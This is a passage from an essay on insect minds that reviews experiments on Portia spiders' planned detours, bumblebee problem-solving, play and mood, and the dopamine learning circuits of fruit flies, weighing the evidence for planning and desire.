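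To test whether a bee uses an abstract rule as information or only follows a habit, researchers would need to change what she wants. In these experiments she nearly always works for sugar, so "enter the arm that matches" could be a habit with an abstract trigger. An experimenter could train a bee with sugar behind the matching pattern and water behind the other one, then overheat her hive so that the colony needed water. If she switched at once to the pattern that differed, even with patterns she had never seen, she would be using the rule as information about where to find things.

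## Planning and new solutions in jumping spiders and bumblebees

In the tests of abstract rules, bees got sugar for the right choice dozens of times, so a sceptic could say that the sugar had strengthened that choice. This explanation is harder to give when an animal solves a new problem at its first attempt, because reward strengthens what an animal has already done. Something else must have led it to the right action, perhaps a combination of what it knows and what it wants.

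Chance and old habits can also produce new solutions. An animal that tries many things may hit on one that works. A person will probably open an unfamiliar door by turning the handle, because they have turned many other handles. To interpret a new solution, experimenters need to know what the animal has done before and how often it would succeed by accident.

### The detours of *Portia*

Some of the most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in their webs. Spiders are not insects, but their brains are just as small. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) note in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that even much larger spiders are estimated to have only tens of thousands of neurons. Like other jumping spiders, *Portia* has two large front eyes that see fine detail, so it can spot prey from a distance. It often has to take a detour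 to reach the prey.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put hungry *Portia* spiders one at a time on a platform 25 centimetres high. From the top, a spider could see two walkways of bent aluminium rod, each running from a vertical pole to a raised dish. A dead spider hung just above one of the dishes, which the researchers picked at random. After climbing down, the *Portia* could not see the prey again until it was well along the correct walkway. The spiders had grown up in the laboratory and took the test only once, so they could not have learned by trial and error which pole to climb. The researchers wiped everything with acetone between tests to remove any trail left by the previous spider.

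In some walkway layouts, the correct pole stood on the far side of the platform from the prey, so the spider had to walk away from the prey to reach the pole. In some, it also had to walk past the wrong pole. In five of the six layouts, spiders touched the correct pole first more often than expected by chance. In the sixth, few spiders chose either pole when the prey was at one of the two dishes.

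Many of the 624 spiders never touched a pole. The proportion that set out varied widely between layouts, but the accuracy of those that did set out did not clearly differ. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can make out the route well enough. If so, the accuracy results come only from spiders that were fairly confident of the route.

Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators*, used a stricter version of a similar test on 15 species. A spider on a tower could see two boxes, one with four lures made from dead spiders and the other with four pieces of green leaf. The tower and walkways stood on a platform in shallow water, which *Portia* avoids, and the spider had to walk directly away from the prey to reach the correct walkway. As soon as the spider left the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and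 leaves. Of the spiders that chose, 251 took the correct walkway and 15 took the wrong one. According to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, each of the 15 species did better than chance. The review interprets the result as a plan of action held in working memory, the short-term store that people use to keep a phone number in mind while dialling.

### A simpler rule

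An older account of detours assumes less cognitive ability. In *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, Hill proposed that a jumping spider heads for a visible part of a plant that may give access to the prey, and remembers the prey's position as it goes. Tarsitano and Jackson describe this as requiring no great insight, because the spider merely moves towards objects that tend to bring it closer. This strategy would work well on most plants, where a branch between the spider and its prey probably leads closer to the prey. But Hill's account doesn't explain how a spider chooses a pole in the opposite direction from the prey, or why it walks past another pole to get there.

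Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a better rule by sorting the routes by whether they led away from the prey, past the wrong pole, or clockwise. None of these features predicted how many spiders would set out. They concluded that *Portia* probably doesn't use a simple rule to choose routes, and suggested studying how it scans the scene. Before it leaves the platform, the spider turns on the spot and points its main eyes at one object after another.

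The spider might choose the correct pole by following a rule about where to look. It would look at the prey, follow whatever leads away from it until its gaze reached the ground, and then walk to that spot. This would work in every layout without the spider imagining itself on the walkway, much as a child can solve a maze on paper by tracing back from the exit. The spider would still have to remember the spot while it climbed down and passed the other pole, so even this rule requires a stored state that guides the spider when the prey is out of sight.

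The rule also doesn't explain one of Tarsitano and Jackson's results. Almost half of the spiders that climbed the wrong pole gave up at the top. Spiders on the right pole were much less likely to give up there, though the prey was out of sight from both. A spider that had only followed its gaze to a pole could not notice a mistake when it arrived. Perhaps the spider compares the walkway in front of it with the one it saw earlier, or with its memory of where the prey is. The spiders that chose the wrong pole may instead have been less sure from the start and so quicker to give up, but then one would expect them to give up all along the route.

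Cross and colleagues stress that learning plays no part in these experiments. *Portia* inherits its ability to plan detours, but they don't think the ability is rigid. They seem to be right, because the spider uses it on walkways that neither it nor its ancestors have seen. An inherited programme with a conditional rule, like the one Carruthers proposes for crickets, covers a few situations that recur in every generation. *Portia*'s must handle routes of many shapes, which is easier to explain if the spider represents the route.

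*Portia* has been called a Popperian creature, Dennett's term, after the philosopher Karl Popper, for an animal that works out a solution before acting on it. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, has to act first and learn from what happens. *Portia* also learns this way when it plucks the silk of another spider's web to control the resident's behaviour. *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem* (Jackson, Cross and Carter, 2006) describes how it finds effective signals by trial and error. The same spider may therefore use both planning and trial and error, in different situations.

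These experiments provide less evidence about desire. The researchers starved the spiders for ten days and counted only those that stalked live prey afterwards, so every spider in the results wanted the same thing. The data therefore do not show whether a *Portia* that had memorised a walkway to its prey could use the same memory to escape from a predator. Testing this would show whether the spider stores a route or only a plan for catching prey.

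### Strings and balls

Bumblebees can learn to do things they rarely need to do on flowers. In 2016 experiments described by Kovac (2026) in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, they learned to pull a string to get a reward, and untrained bees learned to do this from trained ones. But pulling a string is fairly similar to pulling at the parts of a flower, and a bee that tugs at whatever is near food will sometimes get the reward by chance.

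*Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* (Queen Mary University of London, 2017) describes how Loukola, Perry, Chittka and a colleague taught bumblebees that a ball belonged at the centre of a platform, then made them move a displaced ball there to get food. Some bees watched a trained bee do this, some saw a hidden magnet move the ball, and others found the ball already at the centre with the reward. The bees that had watched a live or model bee learned best.

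The demonstrators always moved the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had fixed the nearer two in place during their training. The observers, tested alone, moved the nearest ball, and they also moved a ball of a different colour, so they had not simply copied the demonstrator's movements. They seem to have learned that a ball at the centre brings food. This could be a fairly simple association, and a bee that had it might just take hold of the first ball she met. The observers also knew before they began where the ball had to end up.

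### The ball and the ceiling

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees, who stacked boxes and climbed up to get it. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues published a version of this problem for bumblebees in *Science*. The arena was about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, too low for a bee to fly in but too high for her to reach the ceiling from the floor. A blue ring, serving as an artificial flower, was on the ceiling above one of four pits. A bee could reach it by rolling a foam ball into the pit below and climbing onto the ball. Each bee had one trial of at most 15 minutes.

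The researchers varied what the bees knew beforehand. According to a CNN report by Prisco, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, one group first drank from the flower on the floor with a ball nearby, then had to push the ball off the flower to drink. A second group encountered only the flower, and a third encountered neither the flower nor the ball.

About 75 per cent of the fully prepared bees solved the problem. Prisco reports that the other two groups could not solve it, but in another account they did so at a much lower rate. Loukola attributes the difference to bees needing to get over their fear of a new object and learn that blue means food.

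This result would be weak on its own. A bee rolling the ball from pit to pit at random would have a one in four chance of finding the right pit each time, and about a 76 per cent chance of finding it at least once in five attempts. Bumblebees also roll balls when there is no reward, apparently as play. Loukola himself said in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* that the bees in the first experiment might have been playing and succeeding by chance.

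The later experiments hid the flower from the place where the ball started.

| Experiment | What the bee had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roll the ball under a flower on the ceiling | Bees with less preparation | About 75% of fully prepared bees succeeded |
| 2a | Roll the ball through a gap in a barrier that hid the flower | None needed to show that the task was possible | 16 of 22 succeeded |
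| 2b | Roll the ball through several compartments | Bees in an arena with no flower | About 80%, if this is the test that NPR describes |
| 3 | Roll the ball into one of two compartments, with the flower hidden | An even chance of choosing correctly | 23 of 30 chose the flower's compartment |

Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* and Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* link the figure of 16 out of 22 to the barrier, while Kovac links it to the basic task.

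In the barrier experiment, the bee had to find the flower, go back to the ball, push it through the gap, get it into the pit and climb on. She couldn't have done this just by holding on to the ball and walking towards a blue ring that she could see from the start. This doesn't by itself rule out luck, because bees that like rolling balls might push one through a gap sooner or later. Experiment 2b addresses this by comparing the results with those from an empty arena, since bees that were only playing should have moved the ball through the compartments just as often without a flower.

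Chance performance is clearest in Experiment 3, where each trial ended when the ball went into one of two compartments. Before the test, the bee had seen the flower above one of them. If all 30 bees had chosen at random, 23 or more would have been right only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the flower's earlier position must have influenced where the ball went.

### Had the bees learned to move the ball?

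In the University of Oulu's press release, *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the researchers' description of their data, lists a type of preparation in which bees "displaced the ball to access reward", which matches the stage in which the ball covered the flower. The bees that succeeded had therefore already earned sugar by pushing a ball, though nobody had taught them to push one under a flower or climb on it.

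The result still has some value, because the bees pushed the ball away from the flower in training but had to bring it to the flower in the test. A bee that just repeated what had worked would have pushed the ball off in any direction. But the training may have made pushing balls attractive in general, and this effect cannot be separated from familiarity using Bhambore's three groups. Doing so would take a fourth group of bees that knew the flower and had lived with a ball, but had never got sugar by moving it. If they also solved the problem, past reward for pushing would matter much less.

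An article on the intelligent-design website Science and Culture questions whether the behaviour is truly innovative, since bees in a 2017 study had already learned to move balls for food. The site is not a scientific journal, but the comparison is reasonable. However, those bees had all learned where the ball should go, and most had seen it move there, whereas no bee in the new study had seen a ball underneath a flower on the ceiling.

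### What the hidden flower shows

Many bees inspected the compartments before moving the ball, and the researchers recorded which side each bee had checked last. If a bee had just looked at the flower's side, she needed to remember it only for a few seconds, as bees do in the matching test. The new finding is that she used this memory to decide where to move another object, the ball.

Some bees corrected themselves, which complicates this. Refractor reports that 16 of the 23 successful bees took the ball straight to the right compartment without first trying the wrong side. If the other seven started towards the wrong side, only 16 of the 30 bees are known to have started correctly, and at least that many would do so by chance about 43 per cent of the time. Some of the seven bees that failed may have started correctly too, so the true number could be higher. The data include whether each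 bee changed course and whether she looked again between pushes, so other researchers can check how the bees started.

A bee that started the wrong way, looked, and changed course would still be interesting, because she would be fitting the ball's movement to the flower's position. But she might then be guided by a very recent memory, and the experiment would be weaker evidence that she had made a plan before she began.

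A bee's success also has a simpler possible explanation. She wants to be where the flower was because she has drunk from it, and she wants to hold the ball because pushing it has earned her rewards or because she enjoys it. If she goes to the flower's place without letting go of the ball, the ball ends up there too, and as she reaches for the ceiling she may well climb on whatever is beneath her. On this account, she doesn't need to know that the ball will make the flower reachable.

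Loukola, one of the researchers, told CNN that the bees knew there was a ball they could move "to make themselves bigger" and had to understand something of the physics. Chittka, who was not involved, compared them with someone who notices that a light bulb needs changing and fetches a ladder from another room. James Nieh, another outside biologist, said more cautiously that the bees can remember a hidden goal and manipulate an object in relation to it. The hidden-flower experiments support Nieh's description well. Chittka's comparison goes further, and Bhambore told Scientific American that the team still wants to find out whether bees understand the objects' physical properties and can tell useful objects from useless ones.

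One could test this by giving some bees a ball too small to help, or by lowering the ceiling until they could reach the flower from the floor. Bees that used the ball to reach the flower should leave it alone in both cases, while bees that merely liked to have a ball with them at the flower would bring it anyway. Bhambore says that a few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The paper does not report this, and a few bees are weak evidence, but their behavior suggests that the flower was their goal and the ball was at most a means to it.

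If bees passed such a test, they would also come close to Dickinson's stricter standard, which Carruthers thought a navigating bee did not need to meet. Moving the ball helps a bee only because of what its new position makes possible, so a bee that moved it for that reason would be representing the effect of her action.

The same arena could be used to test whether bees act on outdated information. After a bee had made her last inspection and gone back for the ball, an experimenter could move the flower to the other compartment and see whether she took the ball to the old place. To test whether bees push the ball because they want the sugar, the experimenter could let half of them drink bitter quinine from a blue ring on the floor just before the trial. Bees that push the ball out of habit or for fun would carry on, but bees that push it to reach the sugar should lose interest in where it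 goes, even without further training with balls, pits or ceilings.

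## Trade-offs, play and mood as signs of wanting

A bee that rolls a ball under a flower seems to want the sugar, but her hunger might only make her quicker to respond to blue rings, balls and anything else linked with food. Psychologists call this kind of bodily state a drive. It makes certain responses easier to trigger but contains no information about what they are for.

Experimenters can look for three things that separate a desire from a drive. A woman who wants a coffee weighs it against her other wants, such as staying dry, so she may stay at home if it is raining hard. She can get the coffee in different ways, such as boiling a kettle or walking to a café. And if an illness puts her off coffee, she loses interest in both the kettle and the café without learning anything new about either.

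Trade-offs are the weakest sign of wanting, because a balance of forces can produce the same behaviour. A dinghy with the wind behind it and the tide against it is slowed by the tide without wanting anything. Pursuing the same goal by different means is better evidence, and bees do fairly well here, since they will fly, pull strings and push balls for sugar, though each of these could be a separate habit. Dickinson's outcome devaluation test, which checks whether an animal works less for a reward that has lost its value, is much harder to run on an insect.

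### Hot feeders and rich sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would put up with heat for better food. They let 41 foragers, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders of one colour held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two, of another colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. Each bee made five to ten foraging trips with all the feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the first pair to 55°C and let her forage again.

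The bees avoided heat when every feeder held 40 per cent sugar solution, and the two heated feeders' share of feeding visits fell from 50 to 30 per cent. The weaker the sugar at the cool feeders, the more the bees fed at the hot ones. The bees also learned to choose with less sampling. They landed on a feeder and left without feeding 2.45 times on average on their first trip, and 1.09 times on their last. Bees cannot judge unscented sugar without tasting it, so they were probably using colour or position to choose.

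Hermit crabs make a similar trade-off, in that it takes a stronger electric shock to drive them out of a shell they like. But a crab can feel both the shell and the shock while it decides. Gibbons and colleagues argue that the bees relied on memories of the feeders, and that the weighing must therefore have happened in the brain, not in the sense organs.

Expecting rich sugar may instead have made the bees less sensitive to heat. In mammals, signals from the brain can dampen the response to injury, for example during a fight. A bee in this state would hardly register the heat, so she would not be weighing it against the sugar. But reduced sensitivity can't easily explain a choice she makes by colour before she reaches the feeder.

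Habit is a more serious alternative explanation, because the unheated phase always came first. In that phase, bees whose alternative was 10 per cent sugar learned a strong preference for the colour of the 40 per cent feeders, while bees with 40 per cent everywhere had no reason to prefer either colour. The first group therefore had a stronger habit when the heat came on. Heating the feeders from the first trip for half the bees would help to separate habit from a judgement about what each feeder offers. The statistical evidence is also modest. If heat had reduced the bees' preference equally whatever the alternative, a result at least this strong would still occur about 4 per cent of the time.

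Bees also seem to balance food against danger in the wild. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* cites work showing that Asian honeybee foragers take account of both food quality and predation risk. A honeybee that has met a predator at a food source also stops other bees from dancing for that source when she gets home, and Asian honeybees adjust these stop signals to the severity of the threat. A simple avoidance reflex would not produce both the foraging choices and the signals, but the two responses could still have evolved separately.

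### Balls that bring no food

During the 2017 ball-rolling experiments, researchers noticed that bumblebees often rolled balls on their way to and from food, for no apparent benefit. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues tested whether this counts as play. They gave 45 young bees a clear path from the nest to unlimited sugar and pollen. Nine wooden balls on one side of the path could move, and nine on the other side were stuck to the floor. The bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days and rolled balls 910 times, including 117 times by one bee.

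The researchers compared this behaviour with five criteria for play that Gordon Burghardt set out in 2005.

| Criterion | What the bees did |
|---|---|
| It has no immediate use | They kept rolling balls after they had found the food, and no ball ever gave any |
| It is voluntary or rewarding in itself | After their first roll, they entered the area with movable balls 1,467 times and the other area 952 times |
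| It differs in form from useful behaviour | They did not probe the balls for food, sting them or try to mate with them |
| It is repeated but not fixed | Rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and covered from 2 to 601 millimetres |
| It begins without stress | They had constant food, and nobody handled them during the sessions |

Galpayage Dona and colleagues also argue against several simpler explanations. Clearing clutter would not explain why the bees rolled the balls in all directions, sometimes onto the path. Searching for food would not explain why rolling increased over several days before it declined, since foraging bees should soon have lost interest. In a second experiment, bees three days old or younger at the start rolled balls 11 times on average, compared with four times for bees at least ten days old. Many mammals also play most during one stage of growing up.

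The third experiment bears most directly on wanting. For two days, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that alternated between blue and yellow every 20 minutes. Half the bees found balls there only when it was blue, and the other half only when it was yellow. Each bee then chose between a blue chamber and a yellow one, both now empty, with baffles blocking the view inside. Most bees preferred yellow, but having found balls in one colour made bees more likely to choose it. A shift this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

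The chamber without balls was empty, so the bees may have liked having objects around them more than they liked rolling. The first experiment partly addresses this concern, because both sides of the path had balls and the bees favoured the movable ones. But these apparently stayed on the right throughout, so a habit of turning right could have contributed. Galpayage Dona and colleagues also can't rule out that bees roll balls because a laboratory gives them too little else to do.

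If rolling is rewarding, bees like something that meets no obvious bodily need, which a short list of drives such as hunger and thirst would not predict. It is less clear that bees want to roll balls in the sense of having rolling as a goal. The colour may have become attractive only because it was linked with a pleasant activity. In Carruthers's newer terms, the experiment is evidence of valence. Evidence of a goal would be, for instance, bees taking an unfamiliar detour to reach balls they remembered.

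### Shaken bees and ambiguous smells

Anxious people tend to expect the worse of two possible outcomes. Researchers test for a similar tendency in animals by teaching them that one signal means something good and another means something bad. They then upset or reward some of the animals and present signals that lie in between. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) counts more than 200 studies using this judgement bias test, which was developed mostly from work on rats. According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, the only invertebrates researchers have tested this way are honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

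Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) ran the first test for pessimistic bias in an invertebrate, reported in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*. They trained harnessed honeybees on two odours mixed in different proportions. A one-to-nine mixture came with sugar, and a nine-to-one mixture came with bitter quinine or weaker sugar. A bee that expects sugar extends her mouthparts. After 12 training trials, they shook 78 bees on a laboratory mixer for a minute, to imitate an attack on the colony, and left 69 alone. Within five minutes they began testing all the bees, without any reward, on the two trained mixtures and three intermediate ones.

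The shaken bees held back their mouthparts more often from the bad smell and from the mixture most like it. They responded to the good smell as often as the others did, so shaking had not made them less inclined to feed in general. Shaking also affected dopamine and serotonin, which nerve cells use as signals. In a separate group of bees, it roughly halved dopamine in the blood and cut serotonin by two thirds.

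Shaking had its largest effect on how the bees responded to the bad smell, whereas pessimism should have its largest effect on responses to ambiguous smells. Holding back from the bad smell was also the correct response, so the shaken bees could have been better at telling the smells apart, perhaps because shaking sharpened their attention or strengthened their memory of the training. Bateson and colleagues point out that the task was hard and that some bees still treated the bad smell as good, which would make even that smell ambiguous to them. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't rule out better discrimination.

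### A drop of sugar before foraging

Clint Perry, Lars Chittka and a colleague reported the opposite effect in 2016. They trained bumblebees to expect sugar at one colour and none at another, then gave some of them an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution on the way to the arena. These bees flew to an in-between colour sooner than bees given no drop, but were no quicker to reach either trained colour. This effect depended on dopamine. IBTimes' *Bees can feel happiness too* describes a second experiment, in which bees that had drunk sugar went back to foraging sooner after a simulated spider attack.

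Dopamine's involvement does not show what kind of effect this was, because dopamine also helps honeybees learn to associate smells with quinine, as Bateson and colleagues note. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* proposes that the drop increased the bees' appetite, making them more willing to try an ambiguous flower. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so this only replaces one emotion-related explanation with another.

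The reply has some force if the question is whether bees have inner states at all. But a drive would produce an appetite that makes every promising flower more attractive, and even the smoke alarm has a drive in that sense. If the proposal is right, we can learn little about mood or desire from the sweet drop.

Another explanation concerns what the bees had learned. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) used six colours, A to F, running from green to blue, and trained bumblebees to find sugar at C and only water at F. Half the bees then received a sweet drop. Each bee visited a display with four flowers of each colour, all holding water, and the researchers counted her first 20 choices.

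Bees without the drop chose B, which they had never seen before, about as often as C. This is a common effect of training called peak shift. Avoiding F had pushed the bees' preference past C, to the side away from F. Bees that had drunk the drop chose D, which lies between C and F, more often than the other bees did, but tended to choose B less often, though B was also new to them. When Strang and Muth trained other bees on the rewarded colour alone, with no colour to avoid, the drop made no difference.

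So the drop may have weakened the influence of the unrewarded colour without creating any general optimism. The researchers counted a fixed 20 choices per bee, so a bee that chose D more often had to choose something else less often, and each group had only about 16 bees. A good mood might also work by making bad experiences count for less, but a change in how past training affects choice would be enough to explain these results.

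### Expecting less

In most of these tests the animal either responds to a signal or doesn't. Motivation, arousal or attention can affect the result as much as judgement does, as *Age and attitude* acknowledges of its own honeybee experiment. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) gave 48 bumblebees two ways to respond. When a screen showed one colour, a chamber on one side held 50 per cent sugar. When it showed the other colour, a chamber on the opposite side held 30 per cent sugar. The other chamber always held water. A bee that was only tired or distracted should have chosen less often or less accurately, without consistently favouring one side.

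Before each test flight, the researchers shook 16 of the bees, briefly trapped another 16 under a sponge on a mechanical arm, and left 16 alone. When the screen showed colours between the two they had learned, the shaken and trapped bees entered the rich chamber less often than the bees left alone. This is the best evidence of pessimism in insects, though the people running the experiment and scoring the videos knew which bees had been stressed.

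Procenko and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that the stressed bees had lowered their estimate of how likely the rich reward was. In a simplified version, let p be the probability, given the colour on the screen, that the rich sugar is available, and treat the strength of the sugar as its value. The rich side is then worth 50p on average and the poor side 30(1 − p). Suppose a colour slightly nearer the one for poor sugar gives p = 0.4. The rich side is worth 20 and the poor side 18, so the bee should choose the rich side. If stress lowers p to 0.3, the values become 15 and 21, and she should switch.

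She would also switch if p stayed at 0.4 but stress reduced the value of the rich sugar from 50 to 40, because the rich side would then be worth 16. The first change is in what she expects, and the second is in how much she wants the sugar. In this simple version, her choice of chamber can't show which change occurred, so we need a separate measure of appetite, such as the drinking speeds that Procenko and colleagues recorded in another 36 bees. If the researchers are right about the cause, the stressed bees' pessimism resembles a change of belief more than a change of desire.

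### Moods that spread

In 2025 a team including Jose Romero-Gonzalez and Fei Peng reported that one bumblebee can pass a positive state to another. According to Mendl, the team trained bees on blue and green flowers, as in the earlier experiments, and timed their visits to intermediate colours. Before the test, each group of 24 bees had one of the experiences below. Encounters with another bee lasted 30 seconds.

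| Experience before the test | Quicker to visit the middle colour? |
|---|---|
| Drank a drop of strong sugar | Yes |
| Drank nothing | No |
| Met a bee that had just drunk sugar | Yes |
| Met a bee that had not | No |
| Saw a bee that had drunk sugar through a long transparent partition | Yes |
| Saw such a bee through a short transparent partition | No |
| Met such a bee in the dark | No |

Contact in the dark had no effect, so smell and touch were not enough. But the result with the short partition is puzzling if the effect depends on sight. The researchers suggest that the long partition forced the bees to stay close together, and Mendl notes that they could check this by measuring how long the bees in each group spent near each other.

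The sight of a lively nestmate might just have excited the observers. According to Refractor, Peng told the news site New Atlas by email that the pattern points to a change of mood, not to arousal or copying. A version of the experiment in a T-shaped maze supports him, because bees there chose between a rich side and a poor side, and excitement alone should not make them prefer one. According to Mendl, the bees in this version drank the sugar themselves, but the researchers' data notes for *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* list bees that had met a fed companion. If the notes are right, the maze result also supports the idea that a bias can spread between bees.

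The observer might still have acquired information rather than a mood. A companion that has just fed is a sign of food nearby, and a bee that took it that way would be more inclined to expect sugar at an ambiguous flower. The researchers could test this by using a companion that has just had a pleasant experience unrelated to food, such as rolling balls.

### From mood to feeling

Mendl distinguishes four components of emotion: behaviour, changes in the body and brain, effects on thinking, and conscious experience. Researchers can measure the first three in a bee but have to infer the fourth, and there is evidence that even people have some emotions unconsciously. Gibbons and colleagues call the trade-off they found consistent with pain but not proof of it, though they think the possibility of suffering is reason enough to take care with insects.

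Bateson and colleagues make no claim about what bees feel, but they argue that it is inconsistent to accept pessimistic choices as a sign of anxiety in dogs and rats but not in honeybees. *Minds without spines* (Mikhalevich and Powell, 2020) argues more broadly that the standards of evidence that justify protecting vertebrates should also apply to insects. Consistency is a good demand, but one could also meet it by trusting the test less in rats. The case for anxiety in dogs also rests on how much their brains resemble ours, so the same test result need not be equally strong evidence of anxiety in bees.

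An insect could also have desires without feeling anything, because a state can set a goal whether or not it is pleasant.

### Spoiling the reward

The trade-offs, ball rolling and biased judgements all suggest that bees give things graded values that affect what they choose. None of these experiments shows that a bee acts on a memory of which particular reward an action or signal leads to. Dickinson would require this, and it is the hardest part of the separate-wants test.

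The hot feeders do not show devaluation, even though a good feeder became unpleasant. The bees met the heat at the feeder itself, so they could learn directly that its colour was now worse, just as a woman might stop going to a café after one bad coffee there.

Gil, Menzel and De Marco (2008), in *Does an Insect's Unconditioned Response to Sucrose Reveal Expectations of Reward?*, came somewhat closer. They gave honeybees sugar rewards that grew, shrank or stayed the same during training. A day later they touched the bees' antennae with sugar solution but gave no reward. Bees that had received growing rewards extended their mouthparts sooner and for longer, so they had remembered something about the trend. They might have expected more sugar, or the rising rewards might have left them more excitable. The experiment doesn't show which, because the researchers never changed the value of the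 reward after the bees had learned about it.

A clean test would use two rewards, as Adams and Dickinson did with rats. Bumblebees could learn that blue flowers give lemon-scented sugar and yellow flowers give mint-scented sugar. In the nest, away from any flowers, the experimenters would then add quinine to make the lemon sugar unpleasant for half the bees and the mint sugar unpleasant for the rest. Finally, each bee would choose between empty, unscented blue and yellow flowers, so that she could not just avoid a smell.

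If the bees with spoiled lemon avoided blue and those with spoiled mint avoided yellow, they would have combined a memory of what each colour offers with a new dislike. A general loss of appetite would reduce visits to both colours equally. If the bees' visits didn't change, they might be acting out of habit, or they might be like the rats that had to taste the sugar again before their dislike affected what they did. Letting some of the bees taste the spoiled sugar a second time in the nest would help to distinguish these explanations.

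## How the fly brain stores what is good and bad

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an insect remembers what a cue leads to or has just come to like the cue. In fruit flies, researchers can also see which connections in the brain change with learning, and switch small groups of neurons on or off while a fly learns or remembers. Most of this work pairs smells with sugar or an electric shock.

### From a smell to a choice

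Smells activate Kenyon cells, small neurons in the mushroom bodies. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win* (2026), a fly has 5,177 of them. It has only 96 output neurons, which carry signals out of the mushroom bodies, and 323 dopamine neurons, most of which respond to reward.

Each smell activates only about 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, partly because other neurons inhibit the rest. If one smell activates a random 100 of 2,000 cells and another activates its own random 100, the two sets will share about five cells, so the fly can change its response to one smell with hardly any effect on its response to the other.

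Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues (2014) reported in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* that some output neurons promote approach and others avoidance. In *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior*, Owald, Felsenberg and colleagues (2015) blocked one group of output neurons in untrained flies, and the flies approached smells they would otherwise have avoided. Activating the same neurons caused avoidance.

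Learning changes the balance between the two kinds of output neuron. If dopamine arrives while a smell is activating Kenyon cells, it weakens the connections from those cells to nearby output neurons. Reward dopamine mostly reaches the neurons for avoidance, and punishment dopamine mostly reaches the neurons for approach. Much of what we would call liking a smell is therefore a weaker tendency to avoid it. For example, a smell might at first drive approach and avoidance with a strength of 10 each, so that the fly has no preference. After the fly has smelled it together with sugar, the smell might still drive approach at 10 but avoidance at only 6, so the fly approaches.

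### Memories without sugar

If dopamine causes the learning, activating dopamine neurons artificially should create a memory without any sugar. Huetteroth, Perisse and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila*, bred flies with a heat-sensitive channel in some of their dopamine neurons. The flies smelled one odour for two minutes at 23°C and another for two minutes at 33°C, which made those neurons fire. When the flies then chose between the two odours in a maze, they preferred the one they had smelled while the neurons were firing. Control flies heated the same way did not show this preference.

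Activating neurons that respond to sweetness produced a memory that formed in both fed and hungry flies but was gone a day later. Activating certain other groups of neurons produced a memory that lasted at least a day. Blocking the sweetness neurons while flies were trained with ordinary sugar impaired their memory soon afterwards but not the next day. Flies therefore seem to record separately that sugar tastes sweet and that it is nourishing.

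Experimenters can also create bad memories. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* reports that activating either of two types of dopamine neuron can substitute for punishment when fly larvae learn about smells.

The signal that stores something as good need not make the fly want more of it at the time. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* (Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that activating all of a fly's reward neurons at once caused aversion in tests of feeding, walking and where the flies chose to be. Later, the flies were attracted to the cue that had accompanied the activation. The researchers think dopamine repels the fly by acting directly on the output neurons, and attracts it later by changing those neurons' connections.

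### Prediction error

Suppose V is the value that a fly predicts for a smell and r is the reward it receives. The difference r − V is the prediction error. In a simple learning rule, after each trial

V becomes V + a(r − V)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Many artificial reinforcement-learning agents use a version of this rule. With a = 0.5 and r = 1, a smell that starts at zero has a value of 0.5 after one rewarded trial, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Each reward changes the value less because the fly expects more of it. If the next trial brings no sugar, the error is −0.875 and the value falls to about 0.44.

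The main alternative is that dopamine neurons respond to the reward itself, regardless of how much the fly expects it. Each reward would then weaken the connections further until they could get no weaker. After enough training, a smell paired with a little sugar would have the same value as one paired with a lot.

In monkeys, most of the recorded dopamine neurons follow the rule. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes how they fire more for an unexpected reward, do not respond to a fully expected one, and fire less when an expected reward does not arrive.

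*Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* (Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny, 2021) models how a fly's brain could compute such an error. (This Bennett is not the philosopher.) In the model, some output neurons feed back to excite dopamine neurons. Reward dopamine neurons receive the reward signal plus the activity of the avoidance outputs, and punishment dopamine neurons receive the punishment signal plus the activity of the approach outputs. The table gives a simplified example with a reward of 1, in which learning silences the avoidance outputs completely.

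| Situation | Approach outputs | Avoidance outputs | Reward dopamine | Punishment dopamine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | +1 |
| Sugar, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
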